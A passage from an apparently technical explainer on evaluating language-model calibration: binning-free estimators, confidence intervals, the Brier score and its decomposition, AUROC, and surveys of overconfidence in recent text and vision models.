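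Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, make the same assumption in their CORP method, which produces a whole reliability diagram. They were responding to diagrams that changed drastically when they drew the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 or 11 bins. CORP uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down:

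1. Sort the answers by confidence and put each distinct value in its own group.
2. If a group has lower accuracy than the group before it, merge the two and compute their joint accuracy.
3. Repeat until accuracy never falls from one group to the next.

Suppose a model gives 20 answers at each of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence, and its accuracies are 50%, 75%, 65% and 90%. The drop from 75% to 65% breaks the rule that accuracy must not fall as confidence rises, so CORP merges the middle two groups into one with an accuracy of 70%. The diagram is then flat between 70% and 80%. For one set of 86 rain forecasts at Niamey, CORP merged every forecast between 17% and 38% into a group in which it rained 12.5% of the time. CORP has no settings to choose, so the same data always give the same diagram.

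The assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises is reasonable for most forecasting systems but may fail for language models. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that isotonic regression gives poorer results when the true curve isn't monotonic. GPT-4o's verbal confidence in Duan and colleagues' test may be such a case, since it ranked answers worse than chance. If accuracy fell steadily as confidence rose, CORP would merge everything into a flat line and hide the reversal. A plain diagram with one point per confidence value is a useful check.

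Smoothing estimates accuracy at each confidence level without bins, by averaging over all the answers and giving the most weight to those with similar confidence. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version by Błasiok and Nakkiran that sets the width of the averaging window automatically and produces both a diagram and a single number, smooth ECE. Smooth ECE measures something slightly different from ECE, so the two aren't interchangeable.

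Chatterjee and Barber's alternative, rankECE, requires no bins or window. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products. For a calibrated model, the differences average zero and are independent from one answer to the next, so the products also average zero. If a model states 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time, both factors average −0.15 and the product averages 0.0225, the squared gap. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true mean squared gap, and it falls well below it only if the true accuracy varies sharply between neighboring confidence values.

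Berta and colleagues instead use separate answers to find a gap and to measure it. Their method, V-ECE, fits a correction to four fifths of the answers and applies it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until every answer has been held out once. The correction only needs to show whether each confidence is too high or too low. V-ECE takes confidence minus outcome for each answer where the correction indicates that the confidence is too high, and outcome minus confidence where it indicates that the confidence is too low, then averages these differences. For a calibrated model, the chosen directions are unrelated to the held-out outcomes, so the expected result is zero. Choosing the wrong direction lowers the expected result, so V-ECE doesn't overestimate the error on average.

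The same paper compares 17 estimators on 176 classifiers of tabular data. It simulated the outcomes from known probabilities, so the true calibration errors were known. Most of the methods that used the same answers both to find gaps and to measure them overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. But ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the standard V-ECE in the size of its errors, and the same-answer methods were better at ranking models. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases, and none of the classifiers was a language model. Equal-count ECE may be good enough with thousands of answers, but these results are weak evidence about benchmarks of 200 questions.

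### Intervals and tests

All these estimates need a margin of error, which is usually calculated with the bootstrap. A program draws 1,000 answers at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recomputes the ECE. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) is typical of current practice, with 2,000 rounds and ten equal-width bins. To compare two methods, it scores both on the same redrawn answers, so that an unusually hard draw affects both.

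*A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) shows that bootstrap intervals for calibration error contain the true value less often than they should, especially when that value is small. One reason is that the original ECE already includes error from noise, and resampling the answers adds more, so an interval entirely above zero does not prove miscalibration. Sun and colleagues derive an interval for the root-mean-square calibration error that can include zero.

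They applied it to four open language models on a 100-question business ethics test. The ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 37.3% for Llama-2-7B, 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, 9.0% for Qwen-3-8B and 7.2% for Qwen-3-14B. Only Llama-2-7B was significantly miscalibrated. The other three may well be miscalibrated too, but 100 questions are too few to show it. For an image classifier tested on thousands of images, an error of 7.5% had an interval from 6.7% to 8.3%.

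A simpler test simulates a calibrated model. It keeps the stated confidences and randomly marks each answer right with the probability the model gave it. It then computes the ECE of these simulated results, repeats the process a few thousand times, and counts how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one. If that happens in 30% of the simulations, the real ECE is no reason to doubt calibration. The test works with any measure and any bins, and it accounts for the noise in each bin.

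Some tests also come with ready-made thresholds. Sun and colleagues relate calibration error to the Hosmer–Lemeshow test from medical statistics, which divides each bin's squared gap by its expected variance and adds up the results. In the three-level example, the bins contribute 1.0, 27.0 and 284.2, for a total of 312. With probabilities fixed in advance, a total above 7.8 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Chatterjee and Barber provide a test based on rankECE.

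A significance test checks only whether a model is perfectly calibrated, and hardly any model is. With 100,000 answers, a gap of one percentage point between stated confidence and accuracy would be statistically significant but might not matter in practice. The size of the gap and its confidence interval are more useful than the test result.

### Answers that are not independent

All these formulas assume that each answer is independent of the others. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that the intervals on their diagrams depend on this assumption. Tests of language models often break it in two ways.

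Running the same questions several times can make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose a researcher asks 50 questions 20 times each, for 1,000 answers. If the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, the last 19 runs add no information about how it would do on other questions, and the effective sample is 50. For a calibrated model at 80% confidence, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy in a single bin is then 0.045, not the 0.010 that 1,000 separate questions would give. Real models can come close to this extreme. Cacioli's small model got 85% of its trivia questions either right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten.

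For the cases in between, a standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective sample size as the number of answers divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per question and r is the correlation between the results of two runs. With m = 20 and r = 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth about 95 independent ones. Repeated runs are still useful for estimating the model's expected accuracy on a particular question, as *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

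When many questions come from one source, a model may get them wrong for the same reason. For example, a reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong with high confidence. The same can happen with questions built from one template, or with price forecasts for shares that rise and fall together.

In both cases, the solution is to resample whole groups in the bootstrap, either a question with all its runs or a passage with all its questions. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) resamples whole questions to compare two measures of confidence. The difference in ECE was clearly above zero for 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The other four all came from a benchmark with only 466 usable questions.

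Test questions that a model saw during training cause a different problem, which grouping cannot solve. A model that has memorized the answers can be nearly certain and nearly always right, so it looks well calibrated. Sun and colleagues showed this by mixing training images into an image classifier's test set. The measured calibration error fell as the share of training images rose, and it was close to zero when the test set contained only training images. Language models may likewise look better calibrated than they are on public benchmarks whose answers have circulated online.

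### Reading a diagram

The best way to read a reliability diagram is to check the number of answers behind each point first, then the intervals, then which side of the diagonal the points fall on, and finally a summary number.

In the three-level example, 600 of the 1,000 answers are at 95% confidence, so the accuracy at that level matters most for a typical answer. Only 100 answers are at 60%. If a model were calibrated, its accuracy on 100 answers at 60% would be between about 50% and 70% in 95 tests out of 100. The observed 55% is within that range, so the 5-point gap could be noise. The corresponding ranges are 75% to 85% for the answers at 80% confidence and 93% to 97% for those at 95%. The observed accuracies, 68% at the 80% level and 80% at the 95% level, are far below those ranges.

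Both of these points are below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident at stated confidences of 80% and 95%. There is too little evidence to judge it at 60%. The ECE of 0.131 comes last because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model that was underconfident by 13.1 points at every level would have the same ECE.

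## Why a calibrated model may still know nothing

When a model's calibration error is low, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows when it is right. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The model's calibration error is close to zero.
2. So about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right.
3. So each of those answers has a 70% chance of being right.
4. So the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

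Given enough answers and sensible bins, a calibration error near zero means that confidence matches accuracy at each confidence level. But calibration is a property of groups, so it doesn't show that the stated confidence is the chance that each answer is right. If 700 of 1,000 answers at 70% confidence are right, each may have had a 70% chance, or 700 of the questions may have been so easy that the model was bound to get them right and the other 300 so hard that it was bound to fail. The reliability diagram is the same in both cases. Even if each answer did have a 70% chance, that wouldn't show that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence would have to differ between them, and calibration doesn't guarantee that it does.

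The chart model from the opening case (Model A) gives all 1,000 charts a 70% chance of a rise. Prices rise in 700 cases, so its ECE is exactly 0, but a program that never opened the image files could have produced the same output. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model can look calibrated by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence, and Wang and colleagues make the same point.

Model B uses two numbers for the same charts:

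| Model B's probability of a rise | Charts | Rises | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| 15% | 400 | 190 | 47.5% |

Model B's ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.19, which is very poor. But unlike Model A, it sorted the charts into a group where prices usually rose and a group where they rose about half the time.

### The Brier score

Perhaps the fault lies with ECE, and a better score would put B ahead. The usual candidate is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the price rises and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. (Brier's original version of 1950 also counted the error on the opposite outcome, so its values are twice as large.)

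Model A scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.210. For Model B there are four kinds of case:

(510 × 0.05² + 90 × 0.95² + 190 × 0.85² + 210 × 0.15²) / 1,000 = 0.2245

So A again scores better than B. Most of B's penalty comes from the 190 charts where it gave a 15% chance of a rise and the price rose, and the 90 where it gave a 95% chance and the price didn't rise.

This is awkward, because the Brier score has a property that ECE lacks: it is a *proper* score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a rise is p and states q. The expected score is

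p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is smallest when q = p. With p = 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30.

Other reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. ECE has a different weakness, in that a forecaster can score well by stating the base rate every time, without finding anything out.

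### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) sets out the two-step derivation.

The first step is to group the cases by forecast. In a group with forecast f, let o be the share of cases in which the event happened. The group's average squared error is

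o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f² = (f − o)² + o(1 − o)

The algebra is the same as before, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. The (f − o)² term measures miscalibration. The o(1 − o) term is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which remains even if the forecast equals the frequency.

The next step concerns that remaining variance. Write ō for the base rate. The variance of all the outcomes together is ō(1 − ō), and it splits into the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the groups' frequencies around ō. The average variance inside the groups is therefore the total minus the variance between groups. Averaging over all cases gives

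Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- **Reliability** is the average of (f − o)². It is the squared calibration error, so despite the name, lower is better.
- **Resolution** is the average of (o − ō)². It is high when the event's frequency differs widely from one forecast value to another.
- **Uncertainty** is ō(1 − ō), which depends only on the test cases.

For Model B, reliability is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.325² = 0.048, and resolution is 0.6 × (0.85 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.475 − 0.70)² = 0.034.

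| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.2245 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.048 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Model A scores better than Model B on both ECE and the Brier score, but its resolution is zero. B's Brier score is worse because its miscalibration raises the score more than its resolution lowers it. Changing the two percentages B states could remove its reliability penalty, but A states the same percentage every time, so changing that percentage could not give it any resolution.

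Confidence scores can have nearly equal calibration errors but very different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three: written confidence, an internal signal from the model, and agreement between repeated answers. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to separate statistically. Agreement had the highest ECE but more than twice the resolution of written confidence. The pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal, which may explain part of the gap.

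Resolution ignores direction, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. A forecaster who gives 100% to every event that doesn't happen and 0% to every event that does has the highest possible resolution. The forecaster's errors show up in the reliability term, which is then 1.

Noise inflates resolution, as it does ECE. Suppose a model spreads 350 forecasts over ten bins at random, with a base rate of 50%. The bins' frequencies will differ by chance, and resolution will average 9/350 × 0.25, or about 0.006, although the forecasts contain no information. Binning also introduces a small error, because the equation is exact only if all the forecasts in a bin are identical. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, puts each agent's 350 predictions into ten bins, and the Brier score calculated from the three terms differs from the directly computed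 score by up to about 0.002.

### Ranking cases with AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination using only the order of the scores. It is the share of all pairs of one true case and one false case in which the true case has the higher score, with each tie counting as half. Unlike resolution, AUROC gives a score of 0 to a forecaster who is always exactly wrong.

Model A gives every chart the same probability, so all its pairs are ties and its AUROC is 0.5, the chance level. For Model B there are 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a rise and a non-rise:

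- in 510 × 210 = 107,100 pairs, the rise has 95% and the non-rise has 15%;
- in 190 × 90 = 17,100 pairs, it is the other way round;
- the other 85,800 pairs are ties.

Its AUROC is (107,100 + 42,900) / 210,000, or 0.71.

That calculation ranks events by their probability. Most studies of language models instead rank the model's own answers by stated confidence, so the "true" cases are right answers and the "false" cases are wrong ones. Model B's 600 forecasts of 95% become answers of "up, 95% sure", of which 510 are right, and its 400 forecasts of 15% become answers of "down, 85% sure", of which 210 are right. The AUROC for these answers is 0.69, close to the AUROC for events, but the two can differ widely.

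Suppose a model answers "up, 90% sure" on half of a balanced set of charts and "down, 90% sure" on the other half, and is right 80% of the time in each direction. Its implied probability of a rise separates rises from falls with an AUROC of 0.80. But its confidence in its answers is always 90%, so that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

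A model that knows nothing about the charts can still get a good AUROC for confidence in its own answers. For each chart in the set with 700 rises, a model could flip a coin and answer "up, 80% sure" on heads and "down, 60% sure" on tails. Its AUROC for rises is 0.5 because the coin flips are unrelated to the charts. But 70% of its "up" answers are right and only 30% of its "down" answers are, so its AUROC for its own answers is 0.70. The excess over 0.5 comes entirely from the model being surer of the more common direction. When one direction is more common in a test, a good AUROC for confidence is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge until someone has checked each direction separately.

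AUROC misses several other things:

- It is blind to calibration. If Model B said 51% and 50% in place of 95% and 15%, its AUROC would not change.
- It doesn't show where the ranking works. A user who acts only on the most confident tenth of answers needs good ranking at the top of the scale, and AUROC gives equal weight to pairs from the middle.
- It can reward knowledge of topics instead of answers. Suppose a model states 90% for all 500 arithmetic questions and gets 450 right, and states 50% for all 500 law questions and gets 250 right. Its AUROC is 0.74, and it is perfectly calibrated too. But within arithmetic, or within law, its confidence is useless for finding the errors.

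### Good calibration without good ranking

The largest comparison of the two properties in language models is the 80-model study by Tao and colleagues from May 2025. They extracted confidence from token probabilities, from a written number, and from a second model's judgment of the doubt in the wording. For each method, they computed ECE with ten bins and AUROC on the model's own answers. The rank correlation between the two measures across models was generally low. For doubt expressed in words it was close to zero, so a model's rank on calibration was almost no help in predicting its rank on flagging its own errors.

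That near-zero correlation may be partly an artifact of the small models' badly formatted replies, which raised their AUROC for reasons unrelated to self-assessment. And within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to have both lower ECE and higher AUROC. Overall, the evidence suggests that good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, though some changes to a model improve both.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates. Tao and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was right 67% of the time, about 15 percentage points less than GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-R1, yet its uncertainty estimates were among the best by all three methods.

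### GPT-4o and the news

Model B has a real counterpart in a study of financial news. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) gave GPT-4o 100,000 Reuters articles, each about a single company, and asked whether the company's share return would be positive ("A") or negative ("B"). The articles dated from October 2023 to December 2024, after the model's training data ended. An answer was right if the share price moved in the predicted direction between the market's open and close on the day of the article.

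Chen and colleagues divided the probability of the token "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B", and called the result's distance from 50% the model's *inner confidence*. They sorted the articles by inner confidence into five equal groups. Accuracy rose steadily, from about 51% in the least confident group to 64.7% in the most confident. Treating every article as independent gives a t-statistic of 28 for the difference, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. The articles aren't fully independent, because about a third of the company-days in the sample had more than one, but the difference would probably still be significant after correcting for this.

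The base rate can't explain the overall pattern. About 50.5% of the returns were positive, based on a weighted average of the proportions Chen and colleagues report for ten company-size groups, so always answering "A" would have been right about half the time. But the task was easier than forecasting because the articles appeared between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., when some of the day's price movement had already happened and an article could even describe it.

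GPT-4o's probabilities were poorly calibrated. When the prompts were reworded, the model gave its chosen letter a probability of about 98% on average. If accuracy was similar to that in the main test, where even the most confident group was right less than 65% of the time, the model was overconfident by more than 30 points. Chen and colleagues say they are testing the ranking of confidence, not its calibration. The difference between 99.0% and 99.9% was still informative, although both numbers were far too high.

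#### Positive and negative calls

Was the model equally good in both directions? The 2026 paper doesn't split accuracy that way. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2025), in *Out of the (Black)Box*, an earlier draft, did so for 10,000 articles about large companies:

| Inner confidence | Right, negative calls | Right, positive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| Fifth tenth | 56.1% | 51.8% |
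| Seventh tenth | 67.7% | 59.6% |
| Highest tenth | 76.2% | 70.9% |

Accuracy rose with confidence for both positive and negative calls, so the pattern can't be explained by random guessing with more confidence in the more common outcome. Negative calls were more accurate than positive ones in each of the six most confident tenths. The overall accuracies imply that only about 30% of the calls in the top tenth, or roughly 300 articles, were negative, so the 5-point difference there could be luck by itself, but luck is less likely to explain a difference that recurs in all six tenths.

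These articles date from 2013 to 2022, a period covered by the model's training data, so the model may have remembered some of the outcomes. The later paper offers indirect support for the asymmetry from newer data. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated buying shares after good overnight news and betting against them after bad news. Among high-confidence calls, most of the profit came from betting against shares. Profit depends on the size of price moves as well as how often the calls are right, so this result doesn't measure accuracy. The asymmetry looks real, but its size in new data is unknown.

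Ranking the model's answers by which tenth they fell into in the draft gives a rough AUROC of 0.58. Given one right and one wrong answer, choosing the more confident one would find the right answer only about 58% of the time. The rise in accuracy from 50% to 72.5% is still useful to someone who can discard the least confident answers.

#### Written confidence in the same task

GPT-4o's written confidence gave mixed results. In the 2025 draft, it ranked answers about as well as inner confidence did, with accuracy rising from 48% in the lowest of four groups to 68.5% in the highest. In the later trading experiment, it did not help. Chen and colleagues measured performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of returns. The ratio was 4.24 using all calls, 5.15 using only those with high inner confidence, and 3.71 using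 only those with high written confidence. The drop from 4.24 to 3.71 was not statistically significant.

Written confidence also depended on direction. Chen and colleagues ran the model 100 times on each of 500 articles, chosen because its answers were split almost evenly between "A" and "B". For the same article, it wrote a confidence 3.4 points higher after answering "A" than after answering "B". The prompt always paired "A" with good news, so the model may have favored either the letter or the good news. This difference would hardly affect AUROC when returns are split almost evenly, but it would make the model look better at judging itself on a test where 70% of the correct answers were "A".

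### Does a proper score settle the matter?

A defender of the Brier score could object that all this is unnecessary. The score is proper, accounts for both calibration and discrimination, and ranks A above B. If B's poor calibration hurts its forecasts more than its information helps them, A is the better forecaster.

For a user who takes the probabilities at face value and might face any decision, A is slightly better on average. One example is a contract that pays 100 if the price rises, which each user buys whenever its expected value exceeds its cost. At a cost of 40, A's user buys all 1,000 contracts and gains 30,000, while B's user buys the 600 at 95% and gains 27,000. At a cost of 75, A's user buys none, while B's user buys the same 600 and gains 6,000. The Brier score in effect averages over every possible cost, with equal weight on each, so a user who faces only one cost, such as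 75, may rightly prefer B despite its worse score.

Propriety is also too weak to support the objection. It guarantees only that a forecaster with given beliefs does best, on average, by reporting them honestly. A forecaster with more information can still fail to outscore one with less, as B does.

The larger problem is that a single score can't show what to fix. Judging by their scores of 0.210 and 0.2245, A and B look like similar, mediocre models. The decomposition shows that A lacks information, which a better model or better inputs might supply, while B's probabilities need adjusting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports all three terms alongside the score for Claude Opus's forecasts on prediction markets.

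Comparing models' Brier scores takes more care when the scores measure confidence in the models' own answers. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that these scores improve with accuracy even if the models' confidence behaves identically. If a model always states confidence q and has accuracy a, its score is q² + a(1 − 2q). At a constant 90% confidence, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.33 and one that is right 80% of the time scores 0.17. The second appears much better at judging its own answers, but neither model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Two models that assign probabilities to the same events share the same uncertainty term in the Brier score, but when they rate their own answers, each model's accuracy determines its uncertainty term.

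Training with only a proper score to guide confidence can lower ECE without raising AUROC. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for a right answer minus the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. At the start, the model almost always stated one of a few high confidence values, and training could only reward values that it tried. So it shifted its answers among those few values until its average confidence was about right, which moved it towards Model A.

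They first widened the range of the model's confidence values before the main training. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result (1 or 0). They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of examples at each target value. Five training methods that started from this fine-tuned model produced lower calibration errors and better discrimination across 16 benchmarks. The Brier penalty had been the right reward, but the model's confidence had varied too little, which the score alone could not have shown.

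## How overconfident current language and vision models are

Most language models are overconfident on average, but how much depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, and committed to their analysis before running it. Mean stated confidence was 88%, while accuracy was 79%. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, average accuracy was 58.6% and the models were overconfident.

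The life-expectancy test LifeEval varies the difficulty without changing the subject by changing how many years a guess may be off. When the guess had to fall within one year of the person's age at death, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true chance of success was 92.0%. Confidence rose by only 46 percentage points, while the chance of success rose by 82.

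Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It can arise without any urge to look competent, because confidence that responds only partly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Michael and colleagues measured how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.17 for five reasoning models, which vendors market as working through a problem before answering, and 0.73 for six ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and a mean confidence of about 80%, so it would look very overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one.

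### ConfidenceBench and its baseline

ConfidenceBench, from July 2026, includes questions that a model should not be able to answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private four-option questions, 50 in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times.

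Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who picks an option at random and states 25% confidence every time.

Random guessing is a poor baseline, so "worse than random" makes these scores sound worse than they are. Three quarters of a random guesser's answers are wrong, which makes its results easy to predict. A model that is right 58% of the time has much less predictable results, and it would score 0.244 even if it stated 58% confidence for every answer. The last column below gives this constant-confidence score for each model, calculated from its accuracy.

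| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

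Of the five models below the random baseline, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than if it had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence. The other four models' stated confidence was of little or no use, which is a milder failing. Claude Opus 4.6 looks better in this comparison than in the official one, and was slightly underconfident in all four categories.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, as they should if they were guessing, but they were right much more often than that. Perhaps the wrong options contained clues to the right answer. The human volunteer got 28% of these questions right, close to chance.

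### Models from the second half of 2026

Evidence on newer models is more limited. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents and ran each question three times. The folder held only the relevant documents in one condition and added many irrelevant ones in the other.

When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its mean confidence was 98.5% and its accuracy was 82.9%, a gap of 16 points. With the full folder, the gap was 19 points. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels, and its gaps were smaller, at 2 points with only the relevant documents and 8 points with the full folder. But when it stated between 80% and 89% confidence, it was right only about 65% of the time in both conditions.

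These gaps are probably overstated, because the grading program rejected some correct answers. For example, it could mark "$8.4M" wrong when the key read "$8.4 million". Sánchez found that accepting a few such equivalents changed 46 answers from wrong to right across six models, and a human review suggested that more correct answers had been rejected. The grader doesn't affect the contrast between one model that states about 98% confidence nearly every time and another that varies its confidence.

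*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a worse failure on a narrower task, judging the age of a text's author. For five of six frontier models, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a stated percentage was better evidence of which model had written it than of whether the answer was right.

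The largest recent gap between predicted and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each before starting. They dropped 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. Over the next three weeks, the model settled 9 of the other 87 (10.3%), although its mean forecast had been 61.7%.

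A calibrated model can pass a test made up of problems it picked for their high forecasts, because events it gives a 62% chance should happen 62% of the time, however it chose them. But this selection prevents any check on forecasts below 50%.

The forecasts were still somewhat useful for choosing problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714. However, the evidence that the forecasts ranked conjectures well is weaker than the evidence that they were overconfident, because there were only nine successes and several of the conjectures were so closely linked that one argument settled two or three of them.

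### Questions about images

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, the broadest calibration study of vision-language models, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested written confidence in three categories of model across four kinds of task and often found notable miscalibration. Models that reason with images as they work were consistently better calibrated, which parallels the LifeEval result for text. A two-stage prompt also improved calibration.

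In a small quiz by Sánchez, newer models had to read values from pictures of charts and tables. The quiz had 34 questions, each in three versions.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
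| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 |

Four of the six models were underconfident. GPT-5.6-sol looks almost perfectly calibrated here and badly overconfident on the financial documents, but its mean confidence was about 98% on both, so the difference comes from its accuracy. Gemini's result is suspect because it got 67.6% of the one-step questions right and 92.6% of the two-step ones. A model that could not read the charts should have done worse on the two-step questions, so a formatting or grading problem may be involved.

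### Why calibration error falls when accuracy rises

A model that always states 85% confidence has a calibration error of 77 points on a test where it gets 8% right, but the same model has an error of only 11 points on a test where it gets 74% right. Reports that newer models are "better calibrated" on a benchmark therefore need checking against the accuracy scores.

The most prominent case is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions across more than a hundred subjects. Its leaderboard lists each model's accuracy and its root-mean-square calibration error in percentage points. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that in early 2025, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 89, and the reasoning model o1 answered 8.0% correctly with an error of 83.

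Those figures are partly due to how the organizers built the test. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If a test keeps only the 200 it got wrong, the model will be 80 points overconfident on that test. This kind of selection raises measured overconfidence most for the models used to filter the questions and for others that make similar mistakes.

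The published numbers also give an upper limit on each model's mean confidence. It is at most accuracy plus calibration error, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the root-mean-square gap. The February 2026 leaderboard scores below are from the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last two rows are from a later version of the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which dates from September 2026 or later.

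| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, early 2025 | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1, early 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro, February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026 | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| First place, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| Second place, late 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |

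Between o1 and the first-placed model of late 2026, calibration error fell by 44 points while accuracy rose by 47. The rise in accuracy is enough to explain the whole improvement, so the newer model may be just as confident as the old one. The second-placed model did express more doubt, since its mean confidence can't have been above about 67%. The third-placed model had almost the same accuracy as the second, 46.4%, but a calibration error of 51.

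Lower confidence had already appeared by August 2025, when Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard included a model with 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34, which puts its mean confidence at 54% or less.

Mistakes in the answer key add to the measured overconfidence because some confident correct answers are marked wrong. According to the encyclopedia entry, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The test's organizers partly replicated the finding and have since revised the questions.

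### Declining to answer

Calibration error doesn't measure how often a model makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could answer every question falsely, state 0% confidence each time and have zero calibration error. Many users would prefer no answer to a false one, even with a warning.

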